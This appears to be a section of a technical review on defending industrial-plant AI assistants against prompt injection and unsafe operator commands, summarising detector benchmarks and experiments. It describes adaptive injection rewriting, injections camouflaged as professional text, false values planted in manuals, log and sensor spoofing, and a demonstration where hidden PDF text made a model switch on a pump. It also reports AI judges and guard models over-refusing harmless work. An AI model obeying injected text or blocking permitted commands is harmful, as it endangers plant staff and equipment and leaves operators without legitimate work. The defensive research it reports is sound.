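An LLM can also act as a judge. It receives the work order and a question, such as whether the notes contain an instruction aimed at an AI model. A judge can use context, for example to recognise that "stop the pump" is addressed to a technician. Each check needs an LLM call, which takes from a fraction of a second to several seconds. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, points out that attackers can also target the judge, because it follows instructions itself. Judges and trained classifiers are both guard models, and plants can also use them to check operators'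 commands.

Marking changes how text is presented to the model without blocking any of it. Spotlighting puts markers around the untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), the markers are meant to supply the boundary between data and instructions that many LLM applications lack. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the document. Both methods add almost no overhead and don't hold up harmless documents, but the model may still follow an instruction in the untrusted text.

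In paraphrasing, an LLM rewrites each document in neutral language before the main model reads it, which may make hidden instructions less effective. This takes at least one extra LLM call per document, and the rewrite can lose details.

A provenance check judges text by its source rather than its wording. It might accept a pump manual only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature, or let the assistant quote a notes field but never take a setpoint from it. These checks are fast, but they can block a genuine old manual that nobody signed, and they let through mistakes from trusted sources. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls for tests in which the attacker knows the rules and tries to forge the provenance labels.

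Schema and range checks apply to values that an LLM has extracted from a text. For example, fixed code might require the "maximum level" field to contain one number between 0 and 3 metres. The check takes milliseconds and protects the software that uses the value, but not the LLM, which has already read the whole text. It also rejects correct values if engineers set the limits too narrowly.

### Detection rates and false alarms

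In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared current detectors on web pages. They collected 38,675 pages with injections, most of which a commercial AI browsing agent had encountered on live websites. They paired each page with a copy without the injection, so a detector could not score well just by recognising the kinds of page where injections are common.

| Detector | Injected pages flagged | Harmless pages flagged |
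|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (small trained classifier) | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra as judge | 97% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 98% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 98% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 11% | 1.4% |

*Results for the HTML version of each page. The middle column follows from the published accuracy, F1 and false-positive rates.*

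If the tank's assistant opened 200 harmless documents a day, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1.4 per cent would hold up about three of them, and one with a rate of 14 per cent would hold up 28.

BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because Chen and colleagues trained it on other pages from the same collection. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading LLMs. But its false-positive rate rose to 7.4 per cent when it received the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format. A plant should test a filter on documents in the exact format its assistant will read.

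Claude Fable 5.1, used as a judge, refused to assess between 25 and 30 per cent of the pages. Counting each refusal as a flag raised its false-positive rate on HTML pages from 7 to 24 per cent, so plant operators have to decide in advance how to handle documents that the judge refuses to assess.

Shire and Kim looked more closely at false positives. In the main test, their best classifier had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2 per cent of harmless texts. They also gave it 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they mentioned subjects such as security, instructions or system prompts. It blocked 31 per cent of them. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because the classifier usually assigned very high confidence to its mistakes. Adding 419 harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false positives on similar, specially written prompts, but the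 rate on the public prompts stayed at 31 per cent.

The classifier wrongly blocked 59 per cent of the harmless public prompts that contained instruction-like wording and 25 per cent of the others. This could be a particular problem in a plant, where work orders and operating procedures consist largely of instructions. Changes in format also led to more errors. The classifier blocked 81 per cent of harmless prompts after the researchers padded them with other text, gave them an official-looking opening or wrapped them in JSON, a format that software uses to exchange data.

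Widely available detectors had different weaknesses. ProtectAI's detector caught 86 per cent of injections in the main test but also blocked 22 per cent of the difficult harmless prompts. PromptGuard 2 blocked 15 per cent of those prompts but caught only 37 per cent of the injections.

The base rate matters as much here as it does for sensors. If one text in ten contains an injection, 89 per cent of the flags from Shire and Kim's best classifier are correct, but the figure falls to 7 per cent if only one text in a thousand contains one.

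### Attackers who revise their wording

Researchers can use a fixed collection of injections to test a filter against existing attacks, but a real attacker can try again after an injection fails. Chen and colleagues simulated this with software that read the AI agent's response to each failed injection, rewrote the injection and tried again, up to 64 times.

The original injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. The revised injections succeeded on 31 per cent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5, and 79 to 95 per cent against five other models. These agents had no separate detector screening their input.

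These attackers could watch the agent's response and start again each time. An attacker who can leave only one note in a work order and never sees the assistant's response would probably succeed less often, though one with a copy of the same assistant could practise on it first.

Revised attacks also succeeded more often when the aim was a false answer than when the agent had to change something, such as a file or a message. The success rates were 41 and 8 per cent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, and 81 and 29 per cent against GPT-5.5. If plant assistants behave similarly, attackers can induce bad advice more easily than an unauthorised setpoint change.

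Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern across 12 published defences. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, including several whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. People in a competition with over 500 participants also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

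*Confidently Wrong* offers an explanation for some of the misses. In a controlled experiment, trained detectors reacted more to harmful-looking content than to the structure of an injection. When the researchers ran the confidently missed injections against live models, they found that the detectors had passed most of the attacks that worked. They also built software that rewrote injections as harmless-looking prose, and the detectors missed nearly all of the rewritten versions. In a plant, an injected request to raise a level by 30 centimetres would also look harmless.

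Chen and colleagues found that in 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that injection when its only job was to look for one. This is a good argument for making detection a separate step, even if the plant uses the same model for detection and the task, rather than dropping the filter and relying on a capable model to ignore injections.

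### An experiment with industrial documents

Researchers at Purdue University have published an experiment on documents like those in a plant. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, gave LLMs six tasks:

- turn a datasheet into a standard digital product description
- summarise the hazards in a chemical supplier's safety sheet
- write maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes
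- extract data from suppliers' quotes
- write quality-control reports from inspectors' notes
- classify goods for customs

Each injection was either hidden in the source document or added to the end of the prompt. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1 per cent) succeeded. The aim of the injection affected the success rate more than the task did.

| Aim of the injection | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
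|---|---|---|
| Falsify information | 74% (procurement) | 97% (predictive maintenance) |
| Leak information | 61% | 71% |
| Break the required format | 61% | 71% |
| Leave information out | 27% (predictive maintenance) | 78% (quality control) |
| Override the instructions | 36% (customs) | 58% (predictive maintenance) |

Injections succeeded 73 per cent of the time at the end of the prompt and 57 per cent inside documents. Filtering only the documents would therefore have missed the more effective injections.

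The overall figure is a poor guide to how the strongest current models perform, because three of the five models tested were small open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which failed between 84 and 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, released in 2024, failed 56 per cent of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model 11 per cent. The paper calls this model "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in one place and "Claude Sonnet 5" in others, so it is unclear which version the researchers tested. Each model generated one source document per task from a template, and the researchers then reviewed and edited the documents, so none were real plant records. The researchers put no separate filter in front of any model.

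Injections that tried to falsify information worked 45 per cent of the time even on the Claude model, and every time on GPT-4o. The Claude model never obeyed an instruction to override its task, and injections that tried to break the format, leak information or leave something out worked on it at most 5 per cent of the time.

Some of these figures may be too high because software scored each output by searching for text that indicated a successful attack. In one procurement task, Claude used the correct price and added a warning that quoted the false one. A simple text search might count that warning as a successful attack. In another task, Claude warned about a confidential reference number but repeated the number in its warning, so the information still leaked.

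### Why false facts are harder to filter

A filter can recognise an instruction to ignore earlier instructions from its wording alone, because it is out of place in a pump manual whatever the plant is doing. A false fact may have no suspicious wording. Suppose someone changes the tank's highest permitted level in the manual from 2.6 metres to 2.9. The sentence still looks like an ordinary specification, so a pattern rule and a judge both pass it. A range check also passes the value, because the tank is 3 metres high.

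A model that never obeys hidden instructions would still be vulnerable to false information, because it has to use facts from documents to do its job. Many of the falsifications in the Purdue experiment told the model that a piece of information was wrong and needed changing, which Watson and colleagues suggest looks like a normal request. A filter could look for such wording, but it would find none if someone typed a false number directly into the source.

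False facts have narrower effects than injected instructions. An injected instruction might make an assistant with several tools do something unrelated to its task, while a false maximum level affects only decisions that depend on that level.

Watson and colleagues recommend checking outputs against several sources. For the tank, software could compare the limit in the manual with those in the engineering database and the PLC. The sources must be independent, as redundant sensors must be, because copies of the same altered manual would all contain the same wrong limit.

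Ganie, Ezzini and Marazi (2026), in *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices*, describe how far fixed checks can go. Their system, CLARITY, configures equipment on a fieldbus, the network that links controllers to sensors, drives and other devices. It works in these steps:

1. Software searches the device's manual for passages relevant to the engineer's request.
2. If the best passage scores too low for relevance, the system stops before it calls an LLM.
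3. An LLM writes the configuration from the passages. The system stops if the accompanying text contains phrases such as "not specified".
4. Fixed code checks for missing fields, wrong data types and values outside the permitted range.
5. Code for the particular network type applies hard limits, writes the values to the device, and reads them back.

In 15 runs on five simulated devices, the system wrote no unsafe values, and every unsuccessful run ended with a visible refusal or error. The fourth step took about 10 milliseconds, compared with nearly 5 seconds for the LLM. For one network type, the LLM left out a required list in all three runs. The fourth step let this through because it had no rule requiring the list, but the final check caught it.

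Ganie and colleagues considered an attacker who plants false values in a manual, but did not test such an attack. They argue that range checks would reject extreme values and that the search would give incoherent text a low score, but acknowledge that a plausible value within the permitted range could get through. For Modbus, a common industrial network protocol, the system allows register addresses from 1 to 65,534. This excludes only two of the 65,536 possible addresses, so almost any false address would pass. Reading a value back would not reveal that it is false, because this only confirms that the device stored it.

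Their proposed remedy is signed documents and proof of where each passage came from. CLARITY already records the source document and page for each passage, which would help staff trace a wrong value, but only after someone noticed it.

The relevance threshold also caused false alarms. On a real 254-page robot manual, the original setting would have rejected five valid requests. A much lower setting gave the right decision on all 12 test requests, so engineers would have to recalibrate the threshold for each collection of manuals.

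### Injections that read like professional text

*Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) found that when injections copied the vocabulary and tone of professional documents, detection fell from 94 to 10 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B as the detector, and from 100 to 56 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Two further studies tested defences against injections of this kind. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) used synthetic financial, legal and general documents. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) used excerpts from real company filings, regulations, medical and scientific abstracts, and reports on software failures. In both studies, an LLM wrote the injections. The table gives results for Claude Haiku 4.5, which both studies used as the agent under attack.

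| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, synthetic documents | Attacks that succeeded, real documents | Legitimate tasks completed, real documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 18.9% | 91.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | – | 15.6% | 86.9% |

Paraphrasing was the best single defence on synthetic documents. It also cut successful attacks from 22 to 10 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 21 to 3 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It added one or two seconds and a fraction of a cent per document. On real documents, it barely changed the rate of successful attacks, and the agent completed fewer of its legitimate tasks. In one example, paraphrasing removed every figure from a sentence about sales, and it could likewise remove the level limit from a work order.

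With synthetic documents, spotlighting halved successful attacks on Claude Haiku but had no effect with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, caused many refusals of legitimate work.

PARSE paraphrases documents while trying to keep their facts. An LLM first estimates how strongly a document gives directions or recommendations. If the score is below 0.5, the document gets an ordinary paraphrase. Otherwise, an LLM scores each sentence for signs of injection and lists the document's facts, and another call rewrites the suspicious sentences. A final step checks that every listed fact is still there and sends the document back once if any are missing. The process costs about one cent per document. A plant could run it when staff add a document to the assistant's library, so operators would not have to wait.

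With PARSE, 19 of 122 attacks succeeded, compared with 31 without a defence. If PARSE had no effect, a reduction this large would occur by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time. Pai compared seven defences with the undefended agent, and a standard correction for that many comparisons requires a figure below 0.71 per cent, so the result is promising but not conclusive. Only Llama Guard 4 met that threshold, but it left many more tasks uncompleted than PARSE did.

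PARSE has two weaknesses that matter for industrial plants. It sent 59 per cent of the documents to ordinary paraphrasing, which had shown no clear benefit on real text. It is also designed to preserve facts, so if the LLM lists a false statement as a fact, the final check ensures that the statement stays in the text. The experiment did not include an attacker who knew how PARSE works.

### Logs that contain an attacker's text

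Logs record text that outsiders supply, such as user names and web requests, so an attacker can put words into a log without permission to edit it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of injections through security logs, reports that production-grade models now largely withstand direct forms of injection.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for an LLM that helps security analysts read alerts. The filter is a proxy, a program that all messages to and from the LLM must pass through. An LLM judge first decides whether a log entry describes an attack or contains an instruction to the model. An entry recording a failed login is a normal description and should pass. If the entry passes, the main LLM analyses it, and another check looks for confidential data in the answer.

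| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless log lines blocked | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without the proxy | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 s |
| Proxy | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 s |
| Pattern rules, then the proxy | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 s |
| Small LLM first, proxy only for suspect entries | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 s |

The proxy was slow mainly because every harmless entry needed three LLM calls. The pattern rules caught all 50 attacks that used encoding, look-alike letters or similar disguises, without a false positive or an LLM call. But they could not clear the remaining entries as harmless, so nearly all of those still went through the slow LLM calls. A small LLM that cleared most entries by itself made the system much faster but missed 42 per cent of the attacks.

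A 14-second delay is acceptable for security staff who take minutes to respond to an alert, but too long for a pump controller that needs a new level reading every second. The delay also limits volume, because a single machine that handled entries one at a time would get through only about 6,100 a day. A plant that logs more entries than that would have to select some first, and the filter would not examine the rest.

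The false-positive rate is only approximate because it is based on one blocked line among 1,000 from ordinary computer and web server logs. The attacks may also have been easier to recognise than a plant attacker's would be, because Koutidis and colleagues took them from public collections of harmful requests and placed them inside log entries. If detectors react mainly to harmful-looking content, as *Confidently Wrong* found, they could do worse on a calmly worded false report that a technician has already checked an alarm. The team did not test industrial protocols or equipment.

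### Sensor data turned into text

Robots are the closest analogy to a plant assistant that receives sensor readings as sentences. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested injections on a simulated wheeled robot whose LLM reads labels through a camera and hears speech through a microphone. The robot's task was to move to zone A, and the attacks tried to send it to zone B. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 83.5 per cent of the time on average across five models.

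Dorzhiev's filter had two stages. Pattern rules first passed any message that looked clean and blocked any message that mentioned both zones. An LLM judge then decided whether to block the other suspicious messages. The filter stopped every attack that used a known pattern.

The filter also flagged none of 20 harmless commands, but that is a small test. A filter that wrongly flags 14 per cent of harmless commands would still pass all 20 about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Each command also named only one zone, so the test could not show how often the filter would block a legitimate order to carry something from one zone to the other.

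Dorzhiev next tried 19 disguised attacks, 30 times each. The filter missed 58 of the 570 attempts, about 10 per cent. All 58 came from two disguises, one of which got through every time and the other 28 times out of 30, so an attacker who found either one would get past the filter almost every time. None of these messages reached the judge because the pattern rules had already passed them as clean, which means this first stage limits what the whole filter can catch.

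Testers also need to run enough trials. One attack on an unfiltered model seemed to succeed every time in five trials, but it succeeded in only 61 of 100.

The filter did not inspect the range sensor's data. Software on the robot sorted 360 distance readings into eight directions, described each as clear or close, and put the description into the LLM's basic instructions. Dorzhiev fed three patterns of false distances into this software, testing each 30 times on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All 90 attempts succeeded. In one pattern, the robot stopped because the other seven directions appeared blocked, even though the description said the way ahead was clear.

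As Dorzhiev acknowledges, this result was predictable because nothing in the system compared the distances with other information. The attacker needed access to the robot's internal message system, which by default does not check who sends a message. Someone with that access could have driven the motors directly, but false readings are harder to notice because the robot's commands then match its own record of its surroundings.

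A text filter would be no better at catching false level readings in the plant, because a sentence reporting a steady level contains no instruction. The filter has to check the original numbers, as with a frozen sensor. Authenticating messages would also have stopped Dorzhiev's attacker from inserting the false distances.

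## Experiments on filters for operators' commands

An operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat interface. The machine has a light curtain, a set of light beams that detects anyone reaching into the danger area. The machine may run at that speed while the curtain is clear, but must stand still while something interrupts a beam. The command is worded the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish a safe command from an unsafe one.

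Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested four language models on commands like this one. None of the models could reliably tell safe cases from unsafe ones without the machine state. When the state was included, the best model judged 13 of 15 pairs of cases correctly and the worst got none right.

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, describe an LLM that reads and changes values on a spray-coating machine through OPC UA. The LLM receives a list of the machine's variables and has to choose the right tool and value from the operator's sentence. Taukoor and colleagues point out that this design has no safety check between the LLM and the controller, although its designers note that one could be added.

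### Why the wording alone cannot settle the answer

The proof that a text-only filter must fail on such commands is short. Let c be the command, s the machine state and σ(c, s) the correct answer. Suppose there are two states that need opposite answers:

σ(c, s₁) = allow and σ(c, s₂) = deny

A filter that receives only the command's text gives the same output in both states, so that output is wrong in one of them.

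On average, a filter that guesses does no better than one that always allows or always denies the command. If the guessing filter allows the command with probability q, whatever the state, it is right in the first state with probability q and in the second with probability 1 − q. Its expected number of correct answers is therefore q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2. It gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most one in four, and both wrong with the same probability.

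The proof doesn't depend on how capable the model is, but it covers only commands whose correct answer changes with the system's state. A request to fill a 3-metre tank to 9 metres is wrong in every state, so a filter can reject it using the text and the permitted range. A text-only filter could also stay safe by refusing every command that might be dangerous in some state, but the operator could then never start the machine. The filter could instead withhold an answer and pass the command to a check that has access to the state.

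### The paired test

Taukoor and colleagues wrote 209 commands for four systems: a conveyor, a mixing tank, a safety door and a filling station. They took the filling station's rules from a real PLC program and made up the rules for the other three. They sorted the commands by what a filter needs in order to recognise the hazard.

| Type of command | What a filter needs | Commands |
|---|---|---|
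| Breaks an interlock | The machine state | 28 |
| Asks for a value outside the permitted range | The range | 35 |
| Asks to bypass a protection | The wording | 87 |
| Claims that someone has approved the action | The wording reveals the claim, but not whether it is true | 10 |
| Harmless | Sometimes the machine state | 49 |

The "harmless" label assumes that guards are in place and the interlock conditions hold. Some of these commands would be dangerous in other states.

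In a separate experiment, the team paired 15 commands with two machine states each. In 12 of the pairs, the states differed in only one value and both obeyed the rules, but the command broke a rule in only one of them. For example, "Switch the heater on" is acceptable at 40 °C but not at 92 °C, and a mixer may run at 350 RPM when its tank is half full but not when it is 5 per cent full. A pair counted as solved only if the model answered correctly for both states. Another 20 unpaired cases brought the total to 50, of which 33 called for a refusal.

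The four models first received only the command. The researchers then added the equipment's variables, ranges and rules, and finally the current state values. They asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 48 / 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 18 / 1 | 6 / 1 | 43 / 11 |
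| Mistral 7B | 17 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 28 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 / 1 | 18 / 0 | 34 / 0 |

*Each cell gives the correct answers out of 50, followed by the solved pairs out of 15.*

The number of correct answers is misleading by itself. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied everything and scored 66 per cent, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34 per cent. Mistral Small scored higher only because two-thirds of the cases called for a refusal, and neither model solved any pairs. Even when also given the state, Llama 3.1 denied 94 per cent of the cases, getting 34 answers right and solving no pairs.

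The few pairs solved without state were luck, because the two prompts in each pair were then identical and the models happened to answer them differently. With state, Mistral 7B solved four of the 15 pairs, close to the 3.75 expected from random guessing. However, guessing would also get both answers wrong in about as many pairs, and Mistral 7B never did. When the researchers swapped the two states within each pair, its answers reversed correctly in four pairs, which suggests that it was using the state values, though seldom. Mistral Small's answers reversed correctly in 14 pairs, Qwen's in 11 and Llama's in one.

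When given the rules but not the state, Qwen produced no usable majority answer in 37 of the 50 cases, and Llama produced none in 15. Some of the replies mentioned the missing values. The test offered only "allow" and "deny", so it could not measure whether the models would have deferred sensibly. When allowed longer replies, both models gave an answer in every case, but Qwen solved only three pairs and Llama none. Requiring a filter to answer yes or no can therefore produce a guess when information is missing.

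### What rules and guard models can catch

Adding the rules helped with commands outside the permitted range. Mistral 7B refused 32 of 35 such commands, up from 8, but it also refused four more harmless ones. Mistral Small refused all 35 with or without the rules, but the rules reduced its refusals of harmless commands from all 49 to 18. The rules made no clear difference to how the models handled requests to bypass a protection or claims of approval.

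Taukoor and colleagues also tested two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3. Neither received the rules or the machine state.

| Commands | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock, not flagged | 28 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Out of range, not flagged | 31 of 35 | 8 of 35 |
| Bypass request, not flagged | 34 of 87 | 2 of 87 |
| Claimed approval, not flagged | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
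| Harmless, flagged | 2 of 49 | 26 of 49 |

At these rates, a plant whose operators send 200 harmless commands a day would get about 8 false alarms a day from Llama Guard 3 and 106 from Granite Guardian 3. The 106 false alarms are nearly three-quarters of the 144 alarms a day that alarm guidelines allow for one operator. If Granite Guardian blocked commands instead of flagging them, more than half of the harmless commands would fail, and operators would probably stop using the interface. The estimate of 106 is rough because the test had only 49 commands. The true figure could be between about 80 and 130 even if the plant's commands resembled those in the test.

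Granite Guardian 3 flagged 43 per cent of the interlock commands but 53 per cent of the harmless ones. Its flags were therefore not useful for identifying interlock hazards, although it caught nearly all the bypass requests. Llama Guard 3 would disturb operators far less, but it missed every interlock command.

A plant might also tell the LLM to refuse unsafe commands instead of translating them. The researchers tried this with Mistral 7B. With the instruction, the model translated 7 of 35 out-of-range commands into proposed actions, down from 30, and 66 of 87 bypass requests, down from 83. All ten claims of approval still led to a proposed action.

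### Checking the action against the machine state

The remedy that Taukoor and colleagues recommend separates understanding the command from deciding whether to allow it:

1. An LLM translates the sentence into a specific change, such as machine speed = 100.
2. Software reads the current machine state from a source that engineers have validated.
3. A program applies every rule that concerns the change, including the light curtain rule.
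4. The program allows or refuses the change.

The state must not come from the operator's message, because someone who types that the curtain is clear may be wrong or lying. A stored value may also be too old for the second step to use, because some SCADA systems collect data only once a minute and a person can reach through a light curtain in far less time.

The researchers' own rule program judged all 50 cases and all 15 pairs correctly, but a perfect score was guaranteed because the same rules had supplied the expected answers. If the researchers had forgotten a rule, both the expected answer and the program's answer would have been wrong, without lowering the score. The result shows that the rules and state values contained enough information to decide each case, but not that the rules would protect a real machine.

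The LLM can also mistranslate a command. The team counted how often the LLM proposed an action but did not check whether the action was what the operator wanted. If an operator asked for 100 RPM and the LLM proposed 150, the program would check 150 and might allow it.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating industrial advice that accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid responses, in addition to "allow" and "refuse", when the evidence is poor or the AI lacks authority. An action that fails any required check is ineligible, however well it does on the others. The AI's authority may shrink during an incident, but a request from the model cannot expand it. The method is a design for evaluation and has not shown that any plant is safe.

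A correct decision can become wrong before the machine acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined 66 tasks in which a software agent reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts on what it read. In 56 of them, a change between the two steps could make the action wrong. Similarly, someone might reach through the light curtain just after the program has allowed the new speed, so the hardware interlock has to stay in place. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) combines a fixed accept-or-reject check with conditions that the software monitors while the robot works. The software can abort the task if one is violated.

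### Would a stronger model be enough?

The command test used specially written commands, hand-picked state values and mostly invented rules. The models were small, open and well behind current ones. They received clean, complete and clearly named state values, with no irrelevant variables, and nobody carried out the commands on real or simulated equipment. Current models may therefore score higher than these did, but data from a real plant may lower the scores.

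A stronger model still needs information about the current state to catch most violations. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar paired test on AI agents that do office work. In a typical case, an agent sends a marketing draft to an outside platform, which breaks company policy only if the draft contains internal prices. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 7 to 13 per cent of the violations when they saw only the final action. When they also received the earlier steps and the relevant records, and had to work out the current state from them, they caught 88 to 97 per cent. Llama Guard 3 stopped none of the state-dependent violations.

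The models also allowed between 82 and 94 per cent of the matching harmless actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most violations but allowed the fewest harmless actions. If it refused harmless plant commands at the same rate, 18 per cent, it would block 36 out of 200 a day.

These results support giving a capable model the state, but the model also has to use it. In one test in *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents received a reasonable request but had to find the warnings, in the project's files, that carrying it out directly would be unsafe. Excluding runs in which the agent was unable to do the task, Claude Opus 4.6 caused or recommended harm 63 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 67 per cent. For a plant, this is a reason to have software fetch the relevant values for every command instead of letting the LLM decide whether to look.

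### Would a guard model with the machine state be enough?

Vyas and Mercangöz compared an LLM judge with fixed checks more directly, in a simulated chemical plant. The judge received the plant's current state, the suspected fault and the command limits. It was the same model that had proposed the action, so it could repeat its own mistake. The fixed checks covered evidence, authority and operating procedures, but did not predict the action's effects. The table shows the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped.

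| Model that chose the actions | No check | LLM judge | Fixed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions only after new events | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The judge with state sometimes made results worse, as it had with the smaller Llama model. Fixed checks were the best arrangement for GPT-5 nano, but for Qwen3 they did slightly worse than no check. Each scenario ran only once per arrangement, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance.

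An action can also be wrong even if it passes every rule about authority and range. In one scenario, the unchecked agent lowered the level setpoint of a leaking drum. More liquid left the drum, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. A check that simulated the next half hour selected a production cut, which kept liquid in the drum until the leak ended. But the check used a perfect copy of the simulated plant, and no such copy exists for a real plant.

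*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) provides the best evidence for relying on a strong model. Claude Sonnet 5 received a summary of a simulated chemical plant's condition, including how close each value was to its limit and how fast it was approaching. The model kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39 runs, compared with 24 for the basic controllers alone. It did so again after Alhazmi removed the program that checked its actions. Across four model configurations, the plant tripped in 3 of 156 runs.

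These models chose their own actions rather than judging an operator's commands. They could select only from a limited set of actions, which included switching on protective controls that engineers had already designed. A fixed table of rules with the same summary and actions kept the plant within its limits just as well, though it identified the cause in only 2 of 15 dangerous situations, while Claude Sonnet 5 identified it in all 15. The case for using an LLM instead of rules to decide whether to allow a command is therefore weak. An LLM could be more useful for explaining a refusal or suggesting an alternative.

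Alhazmi also found that the model's behavior depended heavily on what the summary included. In one scenario, the plant had to change its product mix, and Claude Sonnet 5 took no action in any of three runs. The summary gave the target and the actual value but not the difference between them. After Alhazmi added the difference, the model made the correction every time. Two of the three trips came from sequences in which each action passed the check individually, so a filter that judges one command at a time can miss a harmful sequence.

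A filter can also combine rules with an LLM. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard in which an LLM turns general safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings into precise restrictions, and a program checks the robot's plan against them. This LLM never saw the user's message, so an attacker could not manipulate it directly. The guard reduced the rate at which the best attacks made the robot follow unsafe plans from 92 per cent to 2.3 per cent. An attacker with full access to the guard's internal data succeeded 5.2 per cent of the time. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded three times as often when the LLM had to write the restrictions without first reasoning step by step. The remaining failures came from missing or wrong restrictions, since the program enforced whatever it received.

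Filtering is easier in a plant than for a robot in an unfamiliar building, because the plant's engineers have already named the variables and written many of the rules. For *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to train a guard model to notice from a picture whether a bowl in a microwave was metal or ceramic. Models without this training overlooked such details or reported nonexistent dangers. In a plant, a light curtain reports "clear" or "interrupted", which a simple program can use without interpreting a scene.

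### When the state itself is wrong

A check that uses the machine state is only as reliable as the sensors and network that supply it. If a faulty light curtain always reports "clear", the program will allow the machine to start with someone's arm inside. False distance readings misled Dorzhiev's robot in the same way. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would defeat their guard too. In one of their real-world trials, the guard did not restrict approaching people until the robot had detected a person and added them to its map.

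A check on commands works better if it gets its data by a different route from the AI model. *SiLR* (2026) tested this with LLM agents on simulated power grids. In some attacks, every report that reached the agent contained a false statement that all was normal. The checking program ignored those reports and worked out the violations from the simulator, and none of the 60 attack runs succeeded. However, the simulator always supplied the true state. At a plant, a separate route protects against false reports to the LLM, but not against a faulty sensor that feeds both routes.

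The sensor checks described earlier therefore have to come before the command check. If a value is stale, marked Bad or inconsistent with other readings, the program should hold or refuse the command. This reduces availability somewhat. If a command depends on five sensors and each is independently unusable 1 per cent of the time, all five are usable 95.1 per cent of the time (0.99⁵). The program would then hold about 10 of 200 harmless commands a day, even if its rules contained no errors.

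## Demonstrations, incidents and surveys from industrial systems

A demonstration can prove that an attack can get from a document to a pump, and a survey can estimate how many plants are open to such an attack. Demonstrations, surveys and incident reports cannot show how often a filter works, because that requires a count of attacks attempted with the filter in place. Incident reports also omit attacks that nobody noticed. This evidence is more useful for deciding where a plant needs a filter and which safeguards should not depend on one.

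### Two demonstrations on imitation SCADA systems

In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (July 2025), the OT security blogger veganmosfet connected Claude Sonnet 4 to an imitation of WinCC, Siemens's SCADA software. The connection used an open-source program based on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for giving LLMs access to other software, and let the model read and change values in the imitation plant.

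In the blogger's scenario, an engineer asks Claude to summarise a PDF attached to an e-mail. The visible text is a request for a pay review, but hidden text contains an instruction to switch on the main pump. Claude wrote an ordinary summary and then switched on the pump. No confirmation request appeared, because the user had grown tired of them and clicked "always accept". The damaged machines in the story are fictional.

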